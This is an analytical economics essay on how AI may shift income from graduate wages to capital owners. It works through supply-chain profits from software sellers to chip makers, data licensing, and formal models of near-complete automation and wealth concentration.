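
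The number of shareholders can grow quickly without changing the distribution of capital income much. If shares gain 20 percent, a household with $10,000 invested makes $2,000 and one with $2 million makes $400,000.

### High earners as owners

High earners are more likely than other workers to receive the income that shifts from wages to capital. Many receive part of their pay in shares, and others own the firms they work in. The economists Eric Zwick and Owen Zidar, whose research Lichtenberg describes, find that owners of partnerships and similar private firms account for most of the income growth among the richest 1 percent.

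AI could therefore lower graduates' wages and raise some graduates' incomes at the same time. A law firm might employ five lawyers at 100 each. With AI it needs only four, and it pays them 90 each because there is more competition for jobs. Its wage bill falls from 500 to 360. If clients pay what they did before and the software costs 40, the owner's profit rises by 100. The owner, who is also a lawyer, gains the most, but the statistics would show lower graduate wages and a smaller college wage premium.

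In the same example, an employed lawyer with student debt and no shares has lost income. So the wage gap between graduates and other workers may shrink while the income gap grows between graduates who own businesses or shares and those who live on their salaries.

### Profits and share prices

Owners can become richer because their capital brings in more income or because its market price rises. Only the extra income affects the labour share, because national accounts don't count a rise in share prices as income. Wealth inequality can therefore increase while the split between pay and profit stays the same.

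A textbook formula connects the two:

share price = yearly payout / (return that investors require − expected growth of the payout)

If investors require 6 percent, AI could raise the price of a share from 100 to 133 in either of these ways:

| Situation | Yearly payout | Expected growth | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 4.00 | 2% | 100 |
| Profits have already risen | 5.33 | 2% | 133 |
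| Investors expect faster growth | 4.00 | 3% | 133 |

Shareholders are a third richer on paper in both cases. When profits have already risen, they also receive a third more income each year. When investors only expect faster growth, the payout is still 4, and the price falls back to 100 if they stop expecting it.

US shareholders have recently gained in both ways. Phillips reports that AI has sharply raised the stock market and corporate profits. Corporate earnings reached 13.37 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). They had grown 23 percent in a year while nominal GDP grew 6 percent, so they must have been about 11.5 percent of GDP a year earlier. If profits returned to that share and investors paid the same multiple of profits, shares would lose about 14 percent of their value relative to GDP.

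Even large changes in stock prices shift the distribution of total wealth only moderately. Suppose an economy has 100 units of wealth. The richest tenth owns 74, including 35 in stocks, and everyone else owns 26, including 5 in stocks. A 30 percent rise in stock prices would increase the richest tenth's share of wealth from 74 to 75.4 percent, and a 30 percent fall would reduce it to 72.2 percent.

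Wealth figures from a single year of high share prices are therefore weak evidence that AI has permanently widened the gap between workers and owners. The British simulation predicts a lasting rise in wealth inequality because the return on capital stays higher for decades, and a short boom is not enough to confirm that prediction.

A boom can still leave lasting differences in wealth between individuals. Founders and early employees who sell near the peak keep their gains, and the people who bought from them bear the losses if prices fall. Some of those buyers would be workers who have only recently started to invest.

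## Who earns the income from AI

When an employer spends money on AI that it used to spend on staff, several companies receive part of it. A bank might pay Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, for an AI agent that answers customers' questions. Salesforce pays a model developer such as Anthropic for the model behind the agent. Anthropic rents computers from a cloud company such as Amazon, and Amazon buys chips from NVIDIA. At present, chip companies earn most of the profit in this chain.

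### From the employer to the chip maker

The companies' latest quarterly results, in billions of dollars, are:

| Company | Quarter ending in 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating profit per $100 of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salesforce (software) | 31 October | 11.6 | 2.6 | $23 |
| Anthropic (models) | 30 September | 17.0 | −0.6 | −$3 |
| Amazon Web Services (cloud) | 30 September | 46.0 | 17.8 | $39 |
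| NVIDIA (chips) | 25 October | 115.8 | 77.5 | $67 |

Salesforce makes most of its money from ordinary software. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) puts yearly revenue from its AI agents and the data product sold alongside them at about $3.9 billion, or about 8 percent of the revenue the company expects this year. Salesforce's net income was $2.03 billion, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026).

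Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company mainly blames computing power bought at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under its long contracts. The company also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares, so the net loss is a poor measure of how the business performed.

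Running the models is cheap compared with developing them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives figures for the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.28 billion. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, and computing for research on future models cost $9.7 billion. So for every $100 that customers paid, about $15 went on answering their requests and $60 on research computing. (Anthropic also says it earns more than two dollars per dollar of computing infrastructure. These two items imply only $1.35, so it must be using a narrower definition or a later period.)

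The $85 left after serving customers also has to cover research, so not all of it is rent. Anthropic can't stop spending on research, because its customers would move to a developer with a better model. Competition between developers therefore sends much of their margin to cloud companies and chip makers.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) brought in 23 percent of Amazon's sales and 63 percent of its operating profit. AWS hosts websites and databases as well as AI, and Amazon doesn't report the AI part separately. AWS's operating profit rose 55 percent in a year to $17.77 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), but Amazon as a whole spent $42.4 billion more cash than it took in over twelve months.

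Both figures can be right because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life. Computers bought for $100 billion reduce profit by $20 billion a year if they last five years, but by about $33 billion a year if better chips make them obsolete after three. The cloud profit therefore depends partly on an estimate of how long the computers will be worth running.

NVIDIA and its shareholders are already earning income from AI. The company reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter, about double the figure a year earlier, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks.

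The four revenues can't be added together, because each company's revenue includes money that it passes on. Suppose an employer pays $100 for an AI agent, the software seller spends $30 of it on a model and the cloud company spends $9 on chips. The other payments follow the first-half ratios for Anthropic and the latest margin for NVIDIA:

| Company | Receives | Pays to the next company | Keeps for staff, other costs and profit |
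| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software seller | $100 | $30 | $70 |
| Model developer | $30 | $22 | $8 |
| Cloud company | $22 | $9 | $13 |
| Chip maker | $9 | $2 | $7 |
| The chip maker's suppliers | $2 | | $2 |

In this example, receipts add up to $163, although the employer spent only $100. The software seller keeps the most money but uses much of it to pay staff.

The chip maker actually receives far more money than such payments would provide. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. That includes robots and satellites, but it exceeds the annualized revenue of Amazon Web Services, which is $184 billion (Amazon, 2026). Cloud companies are paying for chips with profits from their other businesses and money from investors and lenders, in the hope that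 customers will pay later. NVIDIA's profits are therefore a poor measure of how much employers have saved on wages so far.

Anthropic has taken on much of the risk that those customers won't appear. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic must pay much of its cloud bill even if its customers use little, but many of those customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If demand fell, the cloud companies could still collect the money as long as Anthropic was able to pay.

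Some of the suppliers also own part of Anthropic, so they would share in its success. Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, states that the company's non-voting shares belong mainly to strategic business partners.

### Four ways to divide one saving

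Suppose accountants charge $110 for a tax return that costs $100 in staff time. With AI, the return costs $60 in staff time and $5 in computing, a saving of $35. The saving can go to an AI supplier, the firm that adopts AI, an owner of data the AI needs, or the customer.

| Situation | Price of AI | Fee for data | Price of the tax return | Who gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One AI supplier, many accounting firms | $38 | | $108 | Supplier $33, customer $2 |
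| Many AI suppliers, only one firm has adopted AI | $5 | | $110 | Adopting firm $35 |
| Many AI suppliers, all firms have adopted AI | $5 | | $75 | Customer $35 |
| The same, but one company owns records that the AI needs | $5 | $33 | $108 | Data owner $33, customer $2 |

The accountants lose $40 of paid work in every row, so wage data would look the same in all four cases. A fall in graduates' pay therefore doesn't show who has gained from it.

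An AI supplier's gain lasts as long as rivals can't offer something similar and customers find it hard to switch. NVIDIA has both advantages, because customers have written their software for its chips. A model developer has less protection, particularly if companies that sell software built on its model can switch to another without the employers who use that software noticing.

The adopting firm's gain usually lasts the shortest time. Once other firms have bought the same AI, one of them will cut its price to win customers, and the rest must follow. A firm can keep its gain for longer if it has something its rivals can't buy, such as a trusted name, its own records or a better way of organising work. It can also keep what it saves on pay if its staff have few other job offers. Makridis and Johnston find that most of the extra revenue in exposed industries has become profit, which could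 mean that these advantages are common or that competition hasn't yet had time to bring prices down.

Customers keep their gain as long as firms keep competing. They receive it through lower prices, so their incomes buy more, but the gain isn't counted as anyone's income. Poorer households benefit directly only if they buy the things that get cheaper. Cheaper legal advice for companies helps them indirectly, if at all.

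### Payments to owners of data and platforms

Income from data has been small so far, and the people who created the data have received only part of it. The largest known payment is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued over books the company had downloaded from pirate libraries. The money is for authors and publishers of about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 a book before legal fees. The whole settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

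The settlement also gives authors no continuing income. The judge had ruled that training a model on books was fair use under US copyright law, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. A developer that buys one copy of each book might therefore owe the authors nothing more. Other courts could decide differently, which would greatly strengthen the authors' position.

Licensing deals run for several years and mostly pay companies. Before its 2024 stock market listing, the discussion site Reddit disclosed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. Reddit kept the money, although its users had written the posts for free. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years, partly as credit towards OpenAI's products. Any share for News Corp's journalists depends on their contracts. The publisher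 HarperCollins did offer authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence to an AI company, and kept the same amount for itself.

Reddit and News Corp can keep charging AI developers because they produce new material every day and can block developers who don't pay. An author whose book is already in the training data has little left to withhold.

After ChatGPT's release, freelancers on the marketplace Upwork in the most affected occupations, such as writing and editing, got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less than other freelancers. Tholen (2026) cites these findings by Hui and colleagues in *From human capital to asset ownership*.

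A marketplace that takes a percentage of those earnings loses income too, unless it raises its fee. With a 10 percent fee on $100 of client spending, the marketplace receives $10 and the freelancers $90. If spending falls to $95 and the fee rises to 11 percent, the marketplace receives $10.45 and the freelancers $84.55. Whether it can raise the fee depends on whether freelancers can find clients elsewhere. Hui and colleagues' results cover only the freelancers, so they don't show that marketplace owners have gained.

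### Proprietary and commodity AI

AI can make workers' output more equal but their pay less equal if it widens the gaps between employers. Chen and Meng (2026) model this possibility in version 2 of *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, dated March 2026. They later replaced that version online with a different study.

In the model, AI adds the same amount to everyone's output at a task:

output = h × φ + α × A

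Here h is the worker's skill, φ is how much the task depends on skill, A is how capable AI is, and α is how useful AI is for the task. Chen and Meng set AI's addition to output at 53 percent of what an average worker produces alone, which shrinks the relative differences between workers by about 34 percent (1 − 1/1.526). They apply this to half of all tasks.

Data, computing power and well-organised work make AI more valuable, and some firms have more of these assets than others. A firm's profit is proportional to K^ε, where K is the quantity of these assets. Chen and Meng assume that proprietary AI raises ε from 0.32 to 0.72. A firm with ten times its rival's assets would then make about five times its rival's profit, up from about twice.

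The last assumption is that firms share some of their profit with staff, so a firm with 10 percent more profit than another pays about 2 percent more for the same worker. A worker at the larger firm would then earn 39 percent more than an equally skilled worker at the smaller one, compared with 16 percent more before AI.

Wage inequality rises if these gaps between firms grow by more than the gaps within firms shrink:

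ξ² × V × (ε₁² − ε₀²) > c² × s × [1 − 1/(1 + a)²]

ξ is the share of a profit difference that reaches wages (0.20), V measures how unequally firms own the assets, and ε₀ and ε₁ are the values of ε before and after AI. On the right, c is the spread of skill among workers (0.35), s is the share of tasks that AI can help with (0.5), and a is AI's addition to average output (0.53).

When AI is a commodity, ε falls, which Chen and Meng expect if open-source models let firms use AI with less capital than their ordinary production requires. A small firm then gets almost as much from AI as a large one. The left side becomes negative, and wage inequality falls whatever the value of ξ. In their calculations, the wage Gini drops by 1.4 to 1.9 points.

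With proprietary AI it rises by 0.5 points, but this number is almost no evidence about the real world, because Chen and Meng required the model to match a rise of 0.5 points as one of six targets. Without that target, the same procedure gives a fall of 0.9 points. The result also changes sign if ξ is 0.15 instead of 0.20, and published estimates of ξ run from 0.07 to 0.25. Chen and Meng describe their contribution as "the mechanism not a verdict on the sign".

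A study of wages in 635 US occupations between 2019 and 2023 found no clear relationship between AI exposure and changes in pay inequality within occupations. This result doesn't test the model, because few employers used generative AI in those years and occupational averages mix many tasks and firms.

A more basic limitation is that the model's Gini covers only wages, not the income of the firms' owners. If firms shared no profit with their staff (ξ = 0), the wage Gini would fall by 1.4 points. Chen and Meng class this as the equalising outcome in their table, but the owners would keep all the extra profit, so a low ξ is worse for the gap between workers and owners.

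The economic model also combines data, computing power and organisation in a single quantity, K. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make one part of K cheap but leave the others as scarce as before. A hospital with good records could still gain more from a free model than a hospital with poor records, and both would have to pay for chips.

### Tholen's argument about rent

Tholen, a sociologist at City St George's, University of London, thinks who controls access to AI matters more for graduates than what the technology can do. He describes AI as a rentier asset, which earns money because its owner can restrict access to something scarce. Few firms can afford to build the infrastructure. Its owners charge for access by subscription or by use, and customers who have built their systems around one provider find it expensive to leave. Owners also add to the scarcity by keeping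 models and training data secret.

Tholen distinguishes two effects on graduates. First, they lose bargaining power when employers can buy a substitute for their knowledge, whoever sells it. Competition among many models worsens this loss by making the substitute cheaper. Second, the gains go to the owners of the cloud platforms and chips that all the models need, instead of spreading through the economy, where workers might have claimed a share.

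Tholen accepts that Anthropic and OpenAI have been losing money. In his view, they both collect rent from their users and pay it to their computing suppliers. The results for the third quarter of 2026 fit that description fairly well. But he argues that the losses don't count against his theory, because he defines rent by how income arises rather than by whether profits are unusually high.

The Marxist critics Maher and Aquanno, whom Tholen answers, object that rent should produce persistently above-average returns, which even leading technology firms don't earn. This matters because a company that charges for access but only covers its costs hasn't made its owners richer. By this stricter definition, NVIDIA is the clearest case of rent in the chain, though some of its profit is a return on earlier research and risk. The evidence of rent is weaker for the cloud companies until it is known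 whether their investment is profitable, and Anthropic's operating results don't yet show rent.

Much of Tholen's evidence on wages and the labour share also predates generative AI, so it does not show how much AI has added to earlier trends.

### Falling prices, rivals and open-weight models

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen steeply, which would not have happened if a few companies controlled AI at every stage. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimates that matching GPT-3.5 on a standard test cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024.

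Developers' revenue has so far grown despite price cuts because customers use far more AI and move to newer, more expensive models. Anthropic says that price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is 3.4 percent of what it would otherwise have earned. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may be part of the reason.

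Open-weight models are a more serious threat to developers. In the $100 example, the software seller paid $30 for a model, and only about $4.50 of that covered running it. Most of the rest paid for research. A seller that downloads a good enough open-weight model doesn't have to pay for the research, because someone else already has. Developers can keep charging for research only while their own models are clearly better.

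The effect on chip makers is less obvious. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and charged about $2 per million output tokens, compared with OpenAI's $60. Investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips, and NVIDIA lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. But NVIDIA's revenue kept rising, and has doubled in the past year to $115.8 billion a quarter. Cheaper models seem to have increased the use of AI enough to offset the lower computing cost of each task, although developers' race to build better models also kept demand for chips high.

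NVIDIA's margin is showing a few signs of pressure. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from about 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent next quarter. Gross profit would still rise from about $87 billion to about $93 billion, because the company forecasts revenue of $130 billion. The largest cloud companies provide 56 percent of NVIDIA's data centre revenue, and Amazon and Google design chips of their own. They have the money and the motive to end NVIDIA's advantage, but the wider public would benefit only if they passed on the savings.

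NVIDIA has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The purchase would give the dominant chip maker some influence over how people find and run the alternatives to proprietary AI, though it wouldn't let NVIDIA withdraw models that people have already downloaded.

Competition among AI suppliers can lower some workers' pay. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI can replace some workers completely, so nobody will pay those workers more than AI costs. If competing suppliers charge $20 for AI that does an hour of their work, these workers can earn at most $20 an hour, but if a monopolist charges $30, they can earn up to $30. The monopoly slows the use of AI and keeps wages closer together, because it also employs fewer of the engineers who build AI, whose pay would otherwise rise fastest. But total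 output is lower than under competition, and the monopolist takes part of it as profit.

In Chen and Meng's model, commodity AI narrows wage gaps because it helps weaker workers, while in Jackson and Kanik's, competitive AI widens them because it undercuts the people it replaces. The two models also group workers differently. If cheap AI mostly undercuts well-paid graduates, it could lower the college wage premium while widening the gap between those graduates and AI engineers.

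Jackson and Kanik also find that a monopolist's profits are at first too small to compensate the workers who lose. A tax on those profits could fully compensate them only once AI had become much more productive. Anthropic has an operating loss, and a tax on model developers' profits would raise little at present even if their products were already lowering wages.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described two possible outcomes in a November speech reported by Reuters. If AI companies keep competing, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", much as the internet did, and small businesses could gain access to skills and information they can't now afford. Otherwise, the gains would go to the people who own or have invested in a few winning companies.

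Customers and capital owners could both gain from AI, at different stages of the supply chain. Models are already getting cheaper and their developers compete hard, while NVIDIA takes most of the profit from the chips. A small accounting firm might pay very little for AI and pass the saving on to its customers, and NVIDIA's shareholders could grow richer because widespread use of cheap AI requires so many chips.

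## Models of near-complete automation

Several economists have modelled an economy in which AI can do nearly all paid work, including the jobs displaced graduates might move into. In these models, the pay gap between graduates and other workers can shrink, reverse or temporarily widen, but it matters less and less for total incomes because most income goes to the owners of computers and other capital.

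### A ceiling on pay

In Jackson and Kanik's model, some workers can't earn more than the cost of the AI that could replace them. With near-complete automation this ceiling applies to almost everyone, and for physical work it includes the cost of robots and energy.

Suppose a financial analyst earns $60 an hour and a cleaner earns $20. Replacing an hour of work takes 15 units of computing for the analyst and 20 for the cleaner, because seeing and moving around a cluttered room takes a lot of computing, even though people find it easy.

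| Cost of one unit of computing | AI cost of the analyst's hour | AI cost of the cleaner's hour | Analyst's pay | Cleaner's pay | Pay ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | $150 | $200 | $60 | $20 | 3.0 |
| $3 | $45 | $60 | $45 | $20 | 2.25 |
| $2 | $30 | $40 | $30 | $20 | 1.5 |
| $1 | $15 | $20 | $15 | $20 | 0.75 |
| $0.50 | $7.50 | $10 | $7.50 | $10 | 0.75 |

The pay ratio falls from 3 to 1.5 without the cleaner gaining anything. Once the ceiling limits both workers' pay, the ratio stays at 0.75, because pay depends only on how much computing each job takes and not on the analyst's years of training.

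The example leaves out analysts who start competing for cleaning work, and it lets the cost of computing fall indefinitely. In a full model of the economy, that cost eventually stops falling relative to other prices, because nobody will rent out a computer that can do any job for less than the value of what it could produce.

### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study how wages change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity, meaning how much computing each requires. They assume that machines can do all tasks up to a certain complexity, and that this limit rises exponentially. As in the task model, the tasks complement one another.

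Labour is scarce, and earns more than a unit of capital does, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

K is the amount of capital, L the number of workers and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. Capital is spread over the share Φ and workers over the remaining 1 − Φ, so the condition means that each automated task has more machines than each human task has workers. With 10 units of capital per worker, labour stops being scarce when machines can do 91 percent of tasks. Too many workers then compete for the 9 percent that still need people, so some return to tasks that machines can do, and every worker's wage is only the return on a unit of capital.

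With that much capital and tasks that strongly complement each other, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent. More capital per worker would delay the drop. Wages therefore depend on whether saving adds machines for people to work alongside fast enough to offset automation, which eventually makes workers too plentiful.

In the long run, the result depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks that still need people. With the values that Korinek and Suh use, their formulas give these growth rates:

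| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Yearly wage growth | Yearly output growth | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% | 2% | Stays above zero |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | Stays above zero |
| 15% | 6% | 18% | Falls towards zero |
| 20% | 0% | 18% | Falls towards zero |

Up to 9 percent a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Beyond that, capital can't keep up, and above 18 percent wages collapse and never recover. (In the paper, the labour share goes to one in the case shown in the third row. That must be a mistake, since wages that grow by 6 percent in an economy that grows by 18 percent become a vanishing part of income.)

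Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and wages and output both grow by about 2 percent. Two other scenarios reach AGI, one after 20 years and one after 5, the ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In the 20-year scenario wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything. In the 5-year scenario they collapse after about three years. In the fourth, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that machines can't yet do. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

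The wage falls by 64 percent in the collapse, from the 1.40 implied by the starting values to 0.50. Output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. For comparison, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030 in the extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an increase that would take about 20 months at 18 percent annual growth.

These simulations treat all workers as identical. In an extension, workers differ in the most complex task they can do. Once machines can do a worker's most complex task, that worker earns the same as a machine, while the remaining workers earn more and more as their numbers shrink. Pay inequality therefore widens, and it disappears only if machines can do every task that people can. The workers whose pay keeps rising need not be graduates, because complexity here means the computing a task requires, not the schooling.

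Another extension suggests that the very high profits of chip makers might not last. When AI can suddenly do many new tasks but chips are scarce, computing capacity earns a much higher return than other capital. Investors then build more capacity until the return falls to the ordinary level, which may take a long time.

A government could protect wages in this model by slowing automation down. In the 20-year scenario, the policy that maximises wage growth has no effect until year 14, and then reserves some tasks for people. Wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing, but output eventually becomes a tiny fraction of what it could have been. Wages could also rise if AI speeds up technological progress, because this makes both workers and machines more productive, even though labour is no longer scarce.

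### Essential and non-essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) looks at where such an economy ends up. He calls work a bottleneck if, without more of it, either output stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. Probable examples are producing food and energy, running logistics and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it. This perhaps includes hospitality, the arts and customer support.

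If AI did only some of the essential work, people would hold back growth in the rest, so it pays to use computing there as well. AI therefore ends up doing some of every kind of essential work, although people may do it too. If all work is essential, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing capacity, H is the computing needed to replace all workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing. People and computers now add to output separately instead of multiplying each other's output. Each worker earns A times the computing needed to replace them in the most computing-intensive task they can do.

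Suppose A, the output per unit of computing, is 2 and each of 100 workers could be replaced by 10 units of computing. Every worker earns 20, and total wages are 2,000. With 1,000 units of computing, output is 4,000 and the labour share is 50 percent. With 100,000 units, output is 202,000 and the labour share is about 1 percent, although every worker still earns 20. The share tends to zero because computing can keep growing faster than the number of people.

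The ceiling on pay also applies to non-essential work. Firms leave some of this work to people because the large supply of workers keeps their pay below the cost of the computing. If pay rose above the ceiling, firms would use AI instead.

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, whereas wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations. The two models start from different economies. Restrepo reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. They would need only their own labour, because his starting economy has no computers, machines or buildings. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines already do 61 percent of tasks at the start, which raises the wage to 1.40. After the collapse, workers earn 0.50, which is what they would earn with no machines at all. Restrepo's result therefore doesn't cover the part of today's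 wages that depends on capital owned by someone else.

The pay gap can also widen before the ceiling sets everyone's pay. If computing is the scarce input, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing is plentiful but the software is missing, pay jumps each time a new program works. People whose essential tasks still need a human earn a large premium until software can do the last of those tasks, so a profession could be unusually well paid shortly before its pay suddenly drops.

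### Separate thresholds for wages and the labour share

AI can raise wages while lowering the labour share well before it can do everything. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, works out the conditions for this in a model where firms use labour, AI capital and ordinary physical capital. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI, and α, the share of income that goes to physical capital.

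- More AI lowers the labour share if σ is above 1.
- More AI lowers wages only if σ is above 1/α, which is about 3 when α is 0.33.

Between the two thresholds, wages rise but output rises faster. The table shows the effect of 10 percent more AI capital. The middle row is Yango's baseline. The other rows apply his formulas and keep AI's share of the combined contribution of labour and AI at 20.6 percent.

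| σ | Output | Wages | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +1.38% | +3.4% | +2.1% |
| 2 | +1.38% | +0.35% | −1.03% |
| 5 | +1.38% | −0.27% | −1.65% |

In the baseline, the labour share falls from 53 to about 52.5 percent. The calculation holds working hours and physical capital fixed, so it leaves out any later investment. In the same model, longer lives make people save more for retirement, which adds capital, lowers its return and raises wages.

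Yango calls the condition for a falling labour share well supported, but most of the estimates he cites put σ between 0.4 and 0.7, a range in which more AI would raise the labour share. Those estimates are for ordinary capital in the past, so they may be a poor guide to AI. If AI can do almost any task, σ should be very high, and Yango's model then predicts lower wages as well as a lower labour share.

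### Income from ownership and saving

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) ask who would receive the income that no longer goes to workers. Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. But if robots can use the hammers, extra capital stays useful and nothing pushes its return down.

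Income inequality would then resemble wealth inequality. Trammell and Patel give a US Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares. If all assets gained equally from automation, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. They expect it to go higher, because shares should gain much more than ordinary houses. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

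Differences in saving would then compound. Suppose one family starts with 10 times as much wealth as another and saves 80 percent of its income, while the other saves 40 percent. If both earn a 10 percent return each year and have no other income, their wealth grows by 8 and 4 percent a year. After 50 years the first family is 66 times as rich as the second, even though the second has seven times what it started with. The gap would grow even faster if the rich also earned higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this could happen because small investors can't easily buy into private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

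Wages have limited this process because someone who inherits nothing can work and save. Full automation would mostly end that, along with poor countries' ability to catch up by giving their workers better equipment. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital, or something close to it, could keep inequality from becoming extreme. They accept that the tax would slow growth and that countries would be tempted to attract robot factories with lower taxes.

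Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share is much more likely than one that reaches 100 percent. For capital to grow without limit, its return has to stay above depreciation plus the return savers demand, no matter how much capital accumulates. If the return falls below that level, the capital share might settle at 60 or 70 percent. Workers would then still benefit from investment, and a tax on capital would lower their wages.

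This is a strong argument against treating a labour share of zero as inevitable, but it does less to weaken the concern about inequality, because a capital share of 70 percent would still make ownership far more important than it is now. Albrecht also writes that labour becomes worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for it. But in Korinek and Suh's model and in Restrepo's, workers whom machines can fully replace still earn what a machine earns, so perfect substitution alone doesn't bring the labour share to zero.

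Other replies question the political and social assumptions. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology writer Ben Thompson doubts that AI could take over everything while property law stayed the same. That is a fair doubt about a forecast for the 22nd century, but it only makes the future distribution of wealth harder to predict and gives no reason to expect it to be more equal.

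Thompson also points out that people found new work when farm jobs disappeared. Korinek and Suh argue, however, that new jobs mostly recombine basic abilities that people already had. Prompt engineering, for example, involves deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. If AI has all those abilities, it can do the new job as soon as the job exists.

### Human services, land and the speed of growth

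The strongest reason to expect a lasting labour share is that customers may want a person to provide some services. Suppose total income is 100, of which wages are 60. Automation raises total income to 2,000, and people spend 10 percent of it on human performers, carers and teachers. Wages more than triple to 200, although the labour share drops from 60 to 10 percent. The labour share can't fall further as long as customers keep spending 10 percent of income on these services.

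Restrepo doubts that people would insist on human services. His example is an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is always available. Full automation, as Trammell and Patel define it, only requires a machine-made alternative good enough that people don't shift their spending to the human version as everything else gets cheaper, so people could still do some jobs. Nobody knows whether such alternatives will exist for most services. Laws could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, but Korinek and Suh expect this to become harder to defend if AI judges turn out to be clearly fairer.

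Physical work could take longer to automate than office work. If people were still needed to build power stations or repair pipes, demand for their labour would rise as AI produced more of everything else, and the labour share might even grow. But under Korinek and Suh's condition, a few such jobs wouldn't keep labour scarce unless the economy also had a great deal of capital per worker. Otherwise, people displaced from other work would crowd into those jobs and push pay down, at least where they could learn the work.

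Scarce land, minerals and energy worsen the outlook for wages. When Korinek and Suh assume that a tenth of output goes to a resource in fixed supply, wages peak after about 10 years even in "business as usual", and labour stops being scarce after 25. The wage settles at 0.14 instead of 0.50. Capital eventually stops growing, which keeps the labour share above zero, though it can still be tiny. Restrepo's guarantee also fails, because his zone without AI would have to compete with AI firms for land. In his model, wages and land income combined would still rise, but this helps only workers who own land.

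Trammell and Patel put natural resources' current share of world income at about 5 percent and see little sign of it rising. They therefore expect resource limits to matter only much later.

Depreciation could slow the process sooner. In Korinek and Suh's model, a fully automated economy grows at the rate

(A − ρ − δ)/η

A is yearly output per unit of capital (0.5), ρ is the discount rate (0.04), δ is depreciation (0.1) and η measures people's reluctance to postpone consumption (2). These values give the 18 percent. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value a year. If all capital depreciated that fast, growth would be 8 percent, and if a unit of capital also produced only 0.3 a year, capital would stop growing. Slower capital growth delays the shift of income to owners, but it also makes it easier for automation to outpace capital. At 8 percent growth,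 wages would collapse if machines took over more than 8 percent of the remaining tasks a year, rather than more than 18 percent.

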